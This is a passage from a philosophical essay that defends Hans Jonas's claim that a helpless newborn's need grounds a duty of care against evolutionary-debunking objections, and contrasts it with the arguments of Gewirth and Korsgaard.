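The obvious objection is that only someone who already cares will feel the demand. A man in the next flat may hear the baby crying, know that she is hungry and alone, and turn up his radio. He has noticed every fact that his neighbours have. Perhaps they differ from him only in that crying babies upset them. On this view, they project their own concern onto the baby and mistake it for a demand that comes from her.

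Biology seems to support the objection. A reed warbler with a young cuckoo in her nest will feed it for weeks, though it has pushed out her own eggs. The chick's open beak and cries affect her in much the same way that a baby's crying affects us. If she could reflect, she might say that the chick's very existence obliged her to feed it. But natural selection explains her urge to feed it, and the urge would be just as strong whether or not she had any reason to do so. Our response to babies evolved in a similar way.

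Jonas partly anticipated this. He distinguished the ground of a duty from people's capacity to feel it, and he thought an ethics needs both. Without the feeling, even the best argument would leave people unmoved, though they would still have the duty. He claimed that nobody could refute the newborn's demand, but he knew that people could resist it or fail to notice it.

His best reply, then, is that the man with the radio is like someone deaf to a fire alarm, whose deafness doesn't show that there is no fire. The explanations given by people who do respond to the baby support this reply. If we ask a passer-by why she picked the baby up, she will talk about the baby's hunger and not about her own tender heart. And suppose a drug in the water were going to make everybody stop caring about babies next year. We think it would still be wrong to leave them to starve. We would see the change as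 a catastrophe and think that we should start building machines now to feed them.

The objector can say that we make this judgement with the concern we have today. That is true, but all our judgements about the future come from our present minds, including our belief that there will still be mountains next year. He can also point out that we can check our belief about the mountains without relying on our feelings about them. Jonas has no check as good as that. He has to rely on the conviction that a helpless baby's need matters, and he can't prove this to somebody who lacks that conviction.

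The history of the feeling doesn't settle the question either. Natural selection also gave us our fear of heights, and cliffs are dangerous. The warbler's response misfires by the standard of reproduction, which explains why she has it, because the cuckoo isn't her chick and does nothing for her own young. But we can't use that standard to decide whether a stranger who feeds an abandoned baby is making a mistake, and hardly anybody believes he is.

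Jonas's reply therefore defends his claim without proving it. It also changes what he can say about ontology. The baby's helplessness may well *ground* a duty to look after her, just as a flatmate's asthma grounds a duty to keep the window open. That seems a good connection between what exists and what people ought to do, but it doesn't require the theory that life affirms itself against non-being. Someone who thought that purposes were an illusion in all creatures simpler than a mouse would have just as much reason to look after the baby.

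### Where the other person comes in

Each of these attempts has to make the other's need matter at some point. Yoshida and Man add half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's. Shreesha and Levin program cells to open a channel and give them all the same face to form. This is unobjectionable in an experiment, but it means that the other's need matters from the start because a designer decided it should.

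Gewirth introduces other people later, in the third step of his argument. The first two steps concern only me, my purposes and my needs. In the third, other people appear as possible threats to my freedom, and I have to think that they *ought* not to interfere with it. This "ought" assumes that my need gives them a reason. If it does, their needs presumably give me reasons as well, and the last step is easy. But Gewirth set out to prove that one person's needs give others reasons. Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public plays a similar role in her argument, and it is just as hard to establish from one agent's point of view.

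Jonas starts with the baby's claim instead of deriving it from my own. This looks like a disadvantage against an egoist, who will refuse that first step, but it seems a more accurate account of why we should help. If the governor asked why he should close the shutters, Gewirth would tell him to think about what he claims for himself, while Jonas would tell him to look at the man in the cell. A governor who closed them only to avoid contradicting himself would have done the right thing for a rather strange reason.

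But once the prisoner's claim is the starting point, the governor's own gap again drops out of the explanation.
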